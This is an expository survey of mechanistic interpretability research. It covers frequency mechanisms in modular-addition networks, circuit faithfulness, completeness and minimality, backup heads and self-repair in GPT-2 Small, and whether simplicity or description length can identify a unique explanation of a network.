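With frequency 14, the nearest rivals are the numbers 8 above and 8 below the right answer, since 14 × 8 is 112, just one step short of a full turn. Frequency 35 gives those two numbers a score of −0.99, which all but cancels their score from frequency 14. Other rivals then come closest, and further frequencies push those down too. If every frequency has equal weight, the lead grows as follows:

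| Frequencies | Score of right answer | Score of nearest rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

The right answer's lead over its nearest rival matters because the network turns scores into probabilities, and each extra point of lead multiplies the odds of the right answer against that rival by about 2.7. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as the rival, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000, while a network with five frequencies would have to multiply them by only about 1.9. Networks probably use several frequencies because large multipliers need large weights, which weight decay discourages.

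The mechanism is elegant, but a smaller one would work. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a wide enough network of ReLU neurons can add correctly with any choice of frequencies, even if every neuron has the same one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that training can produce single-frequency networks but rarely does, because such networks give the right answer only a small lead over the others. The other four frequencies are unnecessary for ranking the right answer first, but the network needs them to reach its low loss.

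Extra neurons also serve a purpose. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies for that modulus. A neuron's output mixes the correct signal with unwanted waves, whose positions depend on where the neuron's own wave starts. When many neurons share a frequency but their waves start at different points, most of the unwanted waves cancel. For a fixed number of neurons, spreading them evenly over every frequency and starting point gave the correct answer the widest lead over the others.

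### How many frequencies, and which ones

The number of frequencies depends heavily on the network's design. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. Any such network that has enough neurons and achieves the widest possible lead must use every frequency, which means all 56 when the modulus is 113. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found that the neurons in a 1,024-neuron network trained to add modulo 15 were spread almost evenly over all the frequencies.

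McCracken and colleagues found far fewer frequencies in networks that have more layers or that learn their own representation of the input numbers. In these networks, the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula shows why so few are enough. With a modulus of 113, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.4. With a modulus ten times larger, six have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.6.

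The training method also affects the mechanism a network learns. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks that learned addition modulo 31 under two learning rules. Under both rules, the networks relied on a small set of frequencies, but under one they spread the computation over more of them.

Simplicity can't explain which frequencies a network learns. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency only rearranges the numbers around the circle, so all 56 frequencies are equally simple. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and each learned a different set of three or four frequencies.

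*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) compares the process to competition between species. An untrained network contains traces of many frequencies, and only a few survive training. Frequencies with strong initial signals and gradients were more likely to survive, and networks with more room to represent each number kept more frequencies. He et al. describe a similar competition within each neuron. The frequency that comes to dominate tends to be the one that starts out strongest and whose input and output waves are already best aligned. Much of the final mechanism therefore depends on the random starting weights.

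### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks may also learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied the strength of attention. With ordinary attention, the transformers learned the method described above, which the researchers call the Clock. It has to multiply cosines and sines together, and attention makes this possible. When the researchers fixed attention to treat all tokens alike, the transformers learned a different method, the Pizza.

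A Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice the midpoint falls in. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

The method works poorly for pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. When the team cut a Pizza network down to its main circle, the network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles. Extra circles help because they use different frequencies, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. This network therefore needed the extra frequencies to get most sums right, not just to increase the correct answer's lead over the others.

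As the team increased the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict test, only about a third of the one-layer transformers and around a tenth of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles at all.

Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the neurons of a given frequency formed the same disc shape, which the Pizza predicts. The pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. McCracken and colleagues go further and propose that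 all the variants implement a single abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

There is strong evidence that the two example networks have similar first layers. Whether they use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a method for searching a graph, which remains the same method whether a programmer implements it with a queue or a linked list. This usage is reasonable, but a researcher who wants to predict the effect of ablating particular neurons needs the details it leaves out. The geometric argument also assumes that each neuron follows a single frequency, so it doesn't show what the networks without circles are doing.

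### What simplicity bias justifies

When a simple rule fits a network's training data, simplicity bias gives researchers some reason to guess that the network has learned that rule. This is a guess about the network's behaviour on new inputs, so researchers can test it by trying some. Simplicity bias doesn't justify the further guess that the network carries out the rule with the fewest possible parts. On that reasoning, a network that adds modulo 113 should use a single frequency, but all five networks of the main design that Nanda and colleagues examined used more than one.

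The mechanism in the adding networks has hundreds of parts, but its description is short because the parts repeat the same calculation. In the main network, 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a pattern based on a single frequency, so one formula and a list of five numbers describe most of what the network does. Researchers who look for repeated patterns may therefore do better than those who look for small circuits. Modular addition is an especially favourable case, though, because it has a symmetry that makes repetition useful, and most tasks have no such symmetry.

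The evidence is also much weaker for large language models. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the training procedure introduces. Simplicity bias makes simpler functions more likely, but it doesn't limit how complex the learned function can be. The simplest function that predicts a large share of human writing may still have an extremely long description.

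## Whether a circuit can be both minimal and complete

The extra frequencies in a network that adds modulo 113 appear unnecessary on one test but necessary on another. This problem is harder in language models, because some of their parts seem to do almost nothing until another part fails.

### Three tests of a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) sets out three tests for a circuit. Let F be a score for performance on a task, M the full network, and C the circuit, which runs with everything outside it ablated. C∖K is the circuit without a group of parts K.

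- A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so that it performs about as well as the network.
- It is complete if |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every group K of the circuit's parts, so that the circuit and the network respond alike to the same damage.
- It is minimal if every part matters under some condition. For each part v there must be a group K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference to the circuit's score.

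Suppose that a network's output is on if part A or part B is on, and both are. If the score is 1 when the output is on and 0 when it is off, the possible circuits behave as follows:

| Parts ablated | Full network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {B} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both {A} and {B} are perfectly faithful, but neither is complete. Ablating A turns off the circuit {A}, while the full network still works through B. Only {A, B} matches the network in every row.

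Suppose either A or B alone can produce the output. An investigator who ablates one part at a time will find that removing either changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will stop at {A} or {B}. The minimality test that Wang and colleagues use avoids this mistake because it lets the investigator ablate B first, after which removing A turns the output off. {A, B} is both minimal and complete by their definition, but stricter definitions of minimality don't allow it to be both.

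### Four grades of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality, each relative to a chosen test of faithfulness. It illustrates them with a six-part network that takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts output 1. Part 1 outputs y. Parts 2 and 3 both output x. Parts 4 and 5 both output 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. Part 6 always outputs 0. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs y.

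| Grade | What it rules out | A circuit that reaches this grade but no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Circuits in which every part is dispensable on its own | All six parts (part 6 does nothing) |
| Locally minimal | Any part that is dispensable on its own | Parts 1, 2 and 3 (2 and 3 can go together) |
| Subset-minimal | Any group of parts that is dispensable together | Parts 2 and 4 (part 1 would do instead) |
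| Cardinally minimal | A smaller faithful circuit anywhere in the network | Part 1, which reaches the top grade |

The lower grades of minimality take fairly little computation to reach. In a network of 1,000 parts, a search that repeatedly halves the range of candidates can find a quasi-minimal circuit with about ten tests of faithfulness. Finding a locally minimal circuit may take up to about a million tests, because each removal can make other parts dispensable.

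The highest grade of minimality is much harder to prove, because examining a circuit doesn't show whether a smaller one exists elsewhere in the model. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so proving by brute force that a ten-head circuit is the smallest would mean testing about 57 trillion combinations of nine heads.

Hadad and colleagues offer a shortcut based on blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of parts such that a circuit fails if it leaves all of them out. Every faithful circuit must therefore include at least one part from each blocking set, and the smallest circuit is the smallest collection that does so. In the A-or-B network, the only blocking set is {A, B}, so either part alone is a smallest circuit. Finding the smallest collection is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly, although modern solvers often succeed. In tests on small image classifiers,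 the shortcut gave a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and a simpler search found some circuits of exactly that size.

The shortcut works only if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The six-part network violates this condition, since part 1 is faithful alone but parts 1 and 2 together are not. Real networks may violate it too, because some of their parts make the right answer less likely.

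Backups create a more basic conflict between minimality and completeness. In the A-or-B network, the complete circuit {A, B} fails all four grades of minimality because it still works if either part is removed alone. If every answer also depended on a third part, D, then {A, B, D} would be quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

Local minimality and completeness conflict whenever two parts of a network, A and B, can each fully replace the other. The network works without A, so a complete circuit that contains A must also work without it, but a locally minimal one must fail. Leaving A out of the circuit doesn't help, because the circuit then fails when B is removed, while the network still works.

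Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) note in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that researchers often define a circuit as minimal if removing any single part makes it match the network less well. This is essentially local minimality. An auditor who applied it strictly would reject the only complete account of a network with a backup.

### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-known example of this conflict is the circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model scored the right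 name higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

Their circuit contains 26 attention heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition from the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
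| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are ablated |

To run the circuit alone, the team replaced the activity of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contained three different names. This preserved information about grammar but removed the clue that one name occurs twice. The MLP layers kept running, so the tests cover only the attention heads.

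The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, which makes it 87 per cent faithful. The circuit also passed the minimality test, since removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value under some condition. That threshold is low, and to reach it for some heads the team had to choose carefully which others to remove first.

The circuit was weakest on completeness. The team couldn't test every group of heads, so they sampled some. When they removed random groups, or all the heads of one kind, the circuit and the model responded similarly. But when they searched for the most damaging groups, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These groups mixed heads of several kinds, and the team couldn't explain them.

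A smaller circuit shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. It had 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and no backup or negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did, so a researcher judging by size and faithfulness would have chosen it. But when the team removed random groups of heads or whole kinds of heads, the model did much better than this circuit because the model still had its backup heads.

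The team found the backup heads by accident. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they ablated the three they had already found, all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. The team had accepted a 13 per cent gap between the circuit and the model, so a search that tolerated the same loss could discard all three name movers, even though they make the largest direct contribution to the right answer in the intact model.

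Only four of the eight backups behave much like name movers. Of the others, two attend to both names equally, one favours the repeated name, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. The team used an arbitrary cutoff to arrive at eight. When the name movers were removed, the negative name movers also changed, and one of them began to support the right answer.

Ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by importance, leaving out the three name movers. With the model intact, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 60 per cent of the time, little better than chance. When the paper instead ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed, the figure rose to 94 per cent. But researchers must already know the main heads to find their backups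 this way.

### How much damage a network makes up for

Backups also occur in models other than GPT-2 Small and in tasks other than predicting names. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer, and its total effect, which is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer.

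For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information. Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

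Ablating a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads while several models processed ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's score and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens the rest of the model overcorrected, and the right answer's score rose after the ablation.

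Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation and involves no backup. In this step, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before producing its final scores. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the scores grow. If the divisor falls by 2 per cent, for instance, an answer's score of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers.

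Repair can also occur because ablating a component removes opposition to it. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of an answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks like 70 per cent repair, although no other component has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but which ones varied with the prompt. For one head in a small model, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

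These findings have different implications for what a complete circuit should include. A neuron that opposes a head is active in the intact network, so it should be included. Rescaling is a side effect of the architecture and requires no extra parts. A dormant backup is harder to decide on because it may contribute almost nothing in normal use. It belongs in an explanation of what the network would do after damage, which the completeness test measures, but arguably not in an explanation of how the network produced a particular answer.

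*Position* lists assumptions behind such experiments, including that there are no dormant parallel circuits that an intervention might activate. None of the ten papers in its main audit had a section on assumptions of this kind.

Partial repair is less of a problem than full repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so those few still stand out if ablation understates their effects. The parts most likely to be misclassified are those near the cutoff and those that the network replaces completely.

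### Why networks have backups

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation, though it might still contribute in models that use it. They conjectured, but didn't test, that gradient descent sometimes breaks parts of the network during training, which would reward having replacements.

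Rushing and Nanda favour another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft answer that each layer tends to improve. An early head that can perform a task does so and produces a signal that the task is done. If that head is missing, the signal is absent, and a later head with the same ability performs the task instead. On this account, backups are ordinary heads whose task has usually been done by an earlier head.

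Some direct evidence supports this hypothesis. When the researchers gave the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began moving names. In more varied text, some of them moved names without any ablation. But the hypothesis doesn't fit every part. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups.

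Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two layers write in the same direction, 0 when their directions are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart showed no such opposition.

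The pattern was absent from the language model OLMo 7B after 5 per cent of its training, visible after 21 per cent, and stronger later. When the team changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. Ablating a layer should therefore remove some of the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair. But the pattern doesn't occur in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

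*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this kind of opposition is already present in the intact model, not a response to damage. In the indirect object task, it identifies seven heads as counterweights, whose effects vary predictably with the strength of the intervention. If this is right, at least some apparent backups are active during normal use, and a circuit that omits them is incomplete even as a description of normal use.

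### Circuits that change with the examples

A circuit can also change when the network and the task stay the same but the researcher uses different examples. According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), adding, removing or replacing a few equivalent examples can alter a discovered circuit unpredictably. A part may then enter the circuit because of which examples the researcher happened to choose.

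To fix this, they repeat the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the parts that appear consistently. In the image experiments, they ran 1,000 searches, each leaving out about 60 per cent of the examples, and kept the parts that appeared in more than about 95 per cent of the searches. These settings guarantee, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that changing any one example won't alter which parts are kept. Other settings extend the guarantee to changing more than one example.

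In GPT-2 Small, the stable circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits with 58 per cent fewer connections on the indirect object task, 38 per cent fewer on a harder version, and 75 per cent fewer on a task about which number is greater. In an image classifier, the parts missing from the stable circuit for digital watches mostly responded to hands, wrists and other things that often appear alongside watches.

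Removing unstable parts removes some irrelevant ones, but it could also remove backups. Suppose a search on the A-or-B network picks A half the time and B the other half. Neither part would reach 95 per cent, so the stable circuit would contain neither and fail. The circuits that Anani and colleagues found did work, so this can't have happened to every essential part. But accuracy with the rest of the network switched off is a test of faithfulness, so we can't tell from it whether the circuits lost backups.

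Small circuits can also be too specific to the inputs that researchers tested, and so look minimal only because the test was too easy. Hadad and colleagues compared two ways of searching for circuits in a classifier of handwritten digits. The ordinary search, which checks a sample of images, found circuits of about 13 neurons, but only 19 per cent of them stayed faithful under every small change to the images within a set range. A search that proved faithfulness across the whole range found circuits of about 16 neurons, but took ten minutes rather than less than a second.

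A search can find different circuits even when the model's computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a word that had followed an earlier sequence. They varied how common the words were. The circuits' connections differed, even between repeated searches with equally common words. Yet connections that appeared only in circuits for rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99 per cent of their performance. The same tests can detect separate mechanisms, since they did find a difference in small networks that used two.

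Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits can make them look much better than they are. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection from each part of the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections. A circuit that looks both small and faithful may therefore score well because of connections that its diagram leaves out.

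One safeguard is a null baseline, a comparison with something that should fail if the explanation is right. Lan and colleagues recommend such checks as part of an audit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one for circuits that handle the distinction between living and non-living things. In four models, the smallest discovered circuit to reach 85 per cent faithfulness scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than an equal number of randomly chosen connections. The circuits were also fairly stable across three sets of examples, with pairs of circuits sharing 80 to 100 per cent of their combined connections.

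A gap that large rules out the possibility that almost any small set of connections would have worked. It is weaker evidence of completeness, because a circuit can outperform random connections without including the network's backups. If the A-or-B network also had hundreds of irrelevant parts, {A} would outperform nearly every randomly chosen single part and still leave out B.

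## Whether simplicity can pick out one explanation

In the A-or-B network, {A} and {B} are equally small and equally faithful circuits, so searching for the smallest one can't single out "the" mechanism behind the behaviour. Statisticians study a similar problem, called identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions can together determine a unique value for each parameter. The model y = (a + b)x is not identifiable, because data can determine the sum a + b but not a and b separately.

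Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets researchers' standards for a valid explanation. They know of no earlier work on circuits that states identifiability as an assumption, but many researchers seem to assume it when they write about "the circuit" for a task.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

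To test the assumption, Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and check each one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation of this network is an account of which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network combines to get the answer, and which neurons carry the intermediate results.

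Researchers can look for such an explanation in two ways, one of which is to find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. The team ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that made no errors. For each neuron in these circuits, they then listed the logic gates consistent with its activations.

Alternatively, researchers can start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. To test neurons thought to carry out a step, they usually record those neurons' activity on one input and insert it while the network processes another. If the neurons do carry out that step, the network's output should match what the algorithm gives after the same swap. The team tested two algorithms for XOR this way.

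Uniqueness failed at every stage:

| Approach | Question | Result in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Is there only one circuit? | No, 85 circuits were perfect |
| Circuit first | Does each circuit have only one interpretation? | No, the average was 536 |
| Algorithm first | Does only one algorithm fit? | No, both algorithms fitted perfectly |
| Algorithm first | Does each algorithm have only one location? | No, the two had 159 perfect locations between them |

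A single neuron can be read as more than one logic gate, which can give its circuit several interpretations. In another XOR network of the same size, one second-layer neuron was least active when both inputs were 1, more active when both were 0, and most active when exactly one was 1. A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher has to choose a threshold between "off" and "on". If the threshold is below the middle level, the neuron computes "not both"; if it is above, the neuron computes XOR, and the output neuron only has to copy it. The circuit containing this neuron had 24 interpretations, all consistent with its activations.

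Larger networks had more explanations. When the team increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the team skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one location for one algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

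The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

The explanations disagree somewhat less than these counts suggest. In the second XOR network, four algorithms passed the algorithm-first test. One combines "at least one" with "not both". Another is the same computation with different labels: it uses the same two neurons but swaps the meanings of on and off, so they stand for "neither" and "both". The other two only add a redundant step. The more serious uncertainty is where the computation happens, since two different first-layer neurons carry "at least one" and either passes the test.

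### Different features from the same model

Researchers who study language models often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a few features from a large dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in several layers of three language models, although an older type of autoencoder was more consistent than a newer one.

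Dictionary size also matters. *Position* cites an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model really uses. Their result doesn't rule out such a list, because each autoencoder might find a different part of it. But someone with only one dictionary can't tell which of its features would also appear in another.

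### Choosing the shortest description

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one of the many valid explanations in their experiments. The 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit all use the same neurons, so counting parts cannot show which is simplest. The researchers also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

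Description length, the number of bits needed to state something in full, is a finer measure. For example, picking one item from a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ items. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data. A general rule saves bits if it replaces a long list of separate cases.

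Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used this principle to divide up a network's weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components that have to meet three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's original weights. This is stricter than faithfulness for circuits, which concerns only behaviour, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.
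- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible to process any one input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little machinery as possible, which means few layers and few directions within each layer.

Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as one component, which would be perfectly faithful and minimal but explain nothing. Treating each neuron as a component would also be faithful, but would make the description needlessly long. A good component can span several neurons and layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, all the weights involved should form one component. Removing that component should affect the output only when the network uses that fact.

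To find components, the method estimates how much each candidate contributes to the output for each input, keeps only the top few and runs the network with those alone. It then adjusts the candidates to bring the reduced network's output closer to the original's, while penalizing complexity and any difference between the candidates' sum and the original weights.

Braun and colleagues tested this on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One compressed many input features into a narrower layer, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions across several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three, with small errors.

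The original method needed too much memory for larger networks, because every component took up as much as the whole network. It also worked only if researchers chose its settings well, including how many components to expect on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with small pieces, each confined to one table of weights. To find out which pieces an input needed, they weakened the others by random amounts and checked that the output stayed the same. This version recovered the mechanisms in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones that the original method couldn't handle.

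Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They added an adversary, a procedure that searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unneeded pieces. The resulting description used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 needed at each token.

The adversary matters for identifiability because it rules out a trivial kind of false explanation, one that invents a separate piece for every training example and uses each piece only on its own example. This would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. It fails when the adversary partly switches on pieces meant for other examples, because they make the output wrong.

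The method seems to avoid producing spurious pieces. When the team allowed it between half and four times the original number of pieces, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000. Competing methods, which build dictionaries of features, used more features whenever they were allowed more. This suggests that stricter tests can remove some of the arbitrariness, although the pieces themselves could differ even when their number is stable.

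The description is still only approximate. When the model ran with only the pieces marked as needed, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. With enough time, the adversary could also change the output drastically by weakening only pieces marked as unneeded.

### The choice of language

A more basic problem is that description length depends on the language of the description. Suppose that a neuron's input is a point on a flat surface, and that two explanations fit every point researchers have tried. In the first, the neuron fires when the point is more than 1 unit to the right of the centre. In the second, it fires when the point is more than 1 unit from the centre in any direction. Researchers could write these explanations using x and y, the distances right and up from the centre, or using r and θ,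 the distance from the centre and the angle.

| Explanation | Using x and y | Using r and θ |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 unit to the right | x > 1 (3 symbols) | r cos θ > 1 (5 symbols) |
| More than 1 unit away | x² + y² > 1 (7 symbols) | r > 1 (3 symbols) |

The first explanation is shorter in x and y, and the second is shorter in r and θ. Testing a point 2 units straight up would show which is right, but then the experiment, not simplicity, would have settled the matter. Real networks raise the same issue. The mechanism for adding modulo 113 has a short description in terms of angles, but describing it weight by weight would take far longer.

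A standard defence of description length is that changing from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of something's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. This difference hardly matters when the descriptions are enormous. But two explanations of a single behaviour may differ by only a few bits, and a translator could easily be longer than that, so the choice of language could change which explanation is shorter.

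Bushnaq and colleagues face a version of this choice when they group pieces that work together into larger components. They score each grouping by its description length. Each time a group is active, they count the bits needed to name it, plus a number α for each piece it contains. Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and that two pieces are each active 100 times, including 50 times together. If the pieces form separate groups, there are 200 activations to describe, and if they form one group there are 150:

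separate groups: 200 × (10 + α)

one group: 150 × (10 + 2α)

If α is 1, the totals are 2,200 and 1,800, so the pieces belong to one mechanism. If α is 10, the totals are 4,000 and 4,500, so they are two mechanisms. A low α suits describing a whole dataset with a shared dictionary of components, while a high α suits describing the components from scratch for every input. The team didn't tune α carefully and rarely relied on the groups, because most pieces made sense individually. They also acknowledge that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

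If researchers agree on a language for stating explanations, simplicity can again pick out a single one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length rather than by the number of active features ensured a unique explanation in terms of features. But they define description length relative to a background theory, so the shortest explanation could change if researchers started from a different theory.

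### Whether other tests can break the tie

If simplicity doesn't single out one explanation, researchers might choose the most faithful one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how well this works for circuits of equal size. They used four automated methods to find circuits for four language-model tasks, including the indirect object task. They replaced all activity outside each circuit with activity from other prompts, then scored the circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then tested each circuit on new prompts and measured how often it gave the full model's answer or, on one task, a correct answer.

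Depending on the search method, the faithfulness score gave a higher rank to the circuit that did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. The average loss from these mistakes was small, at less than two percentage points. Replacing activity outside the circuit in other ways could make the score much less reliable. In one experiment on a year-comparison task, the error rate rose from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent when the team used zeros instead of activity from other prompts.

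The probable cause is that a circuit's parts behave differently when they receive unfamiliar signals from outside the circuit. When the team restored some of the model's original signals for 100 selected persistent errors, the score favoured the better circuit in 96 of them. "Better" here means only that the circuit gave the right answers more often, again with outside activity replaced. The results show that faithfulness scores can be a poor way to break ties, but they don't show which of two circuits the model really uses.

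Explanations based on features can be unstable too. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* compares the 20 strongest features before and after the input is reworded. With a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the overlap to 37 per cent of the combined features, averaged over layers. Rephrasing the whole sentence could reduce it to 13 per cent. For the other models and feature-finding networks, the overlap after a one-word change ranged from 49 to 79 per cent.

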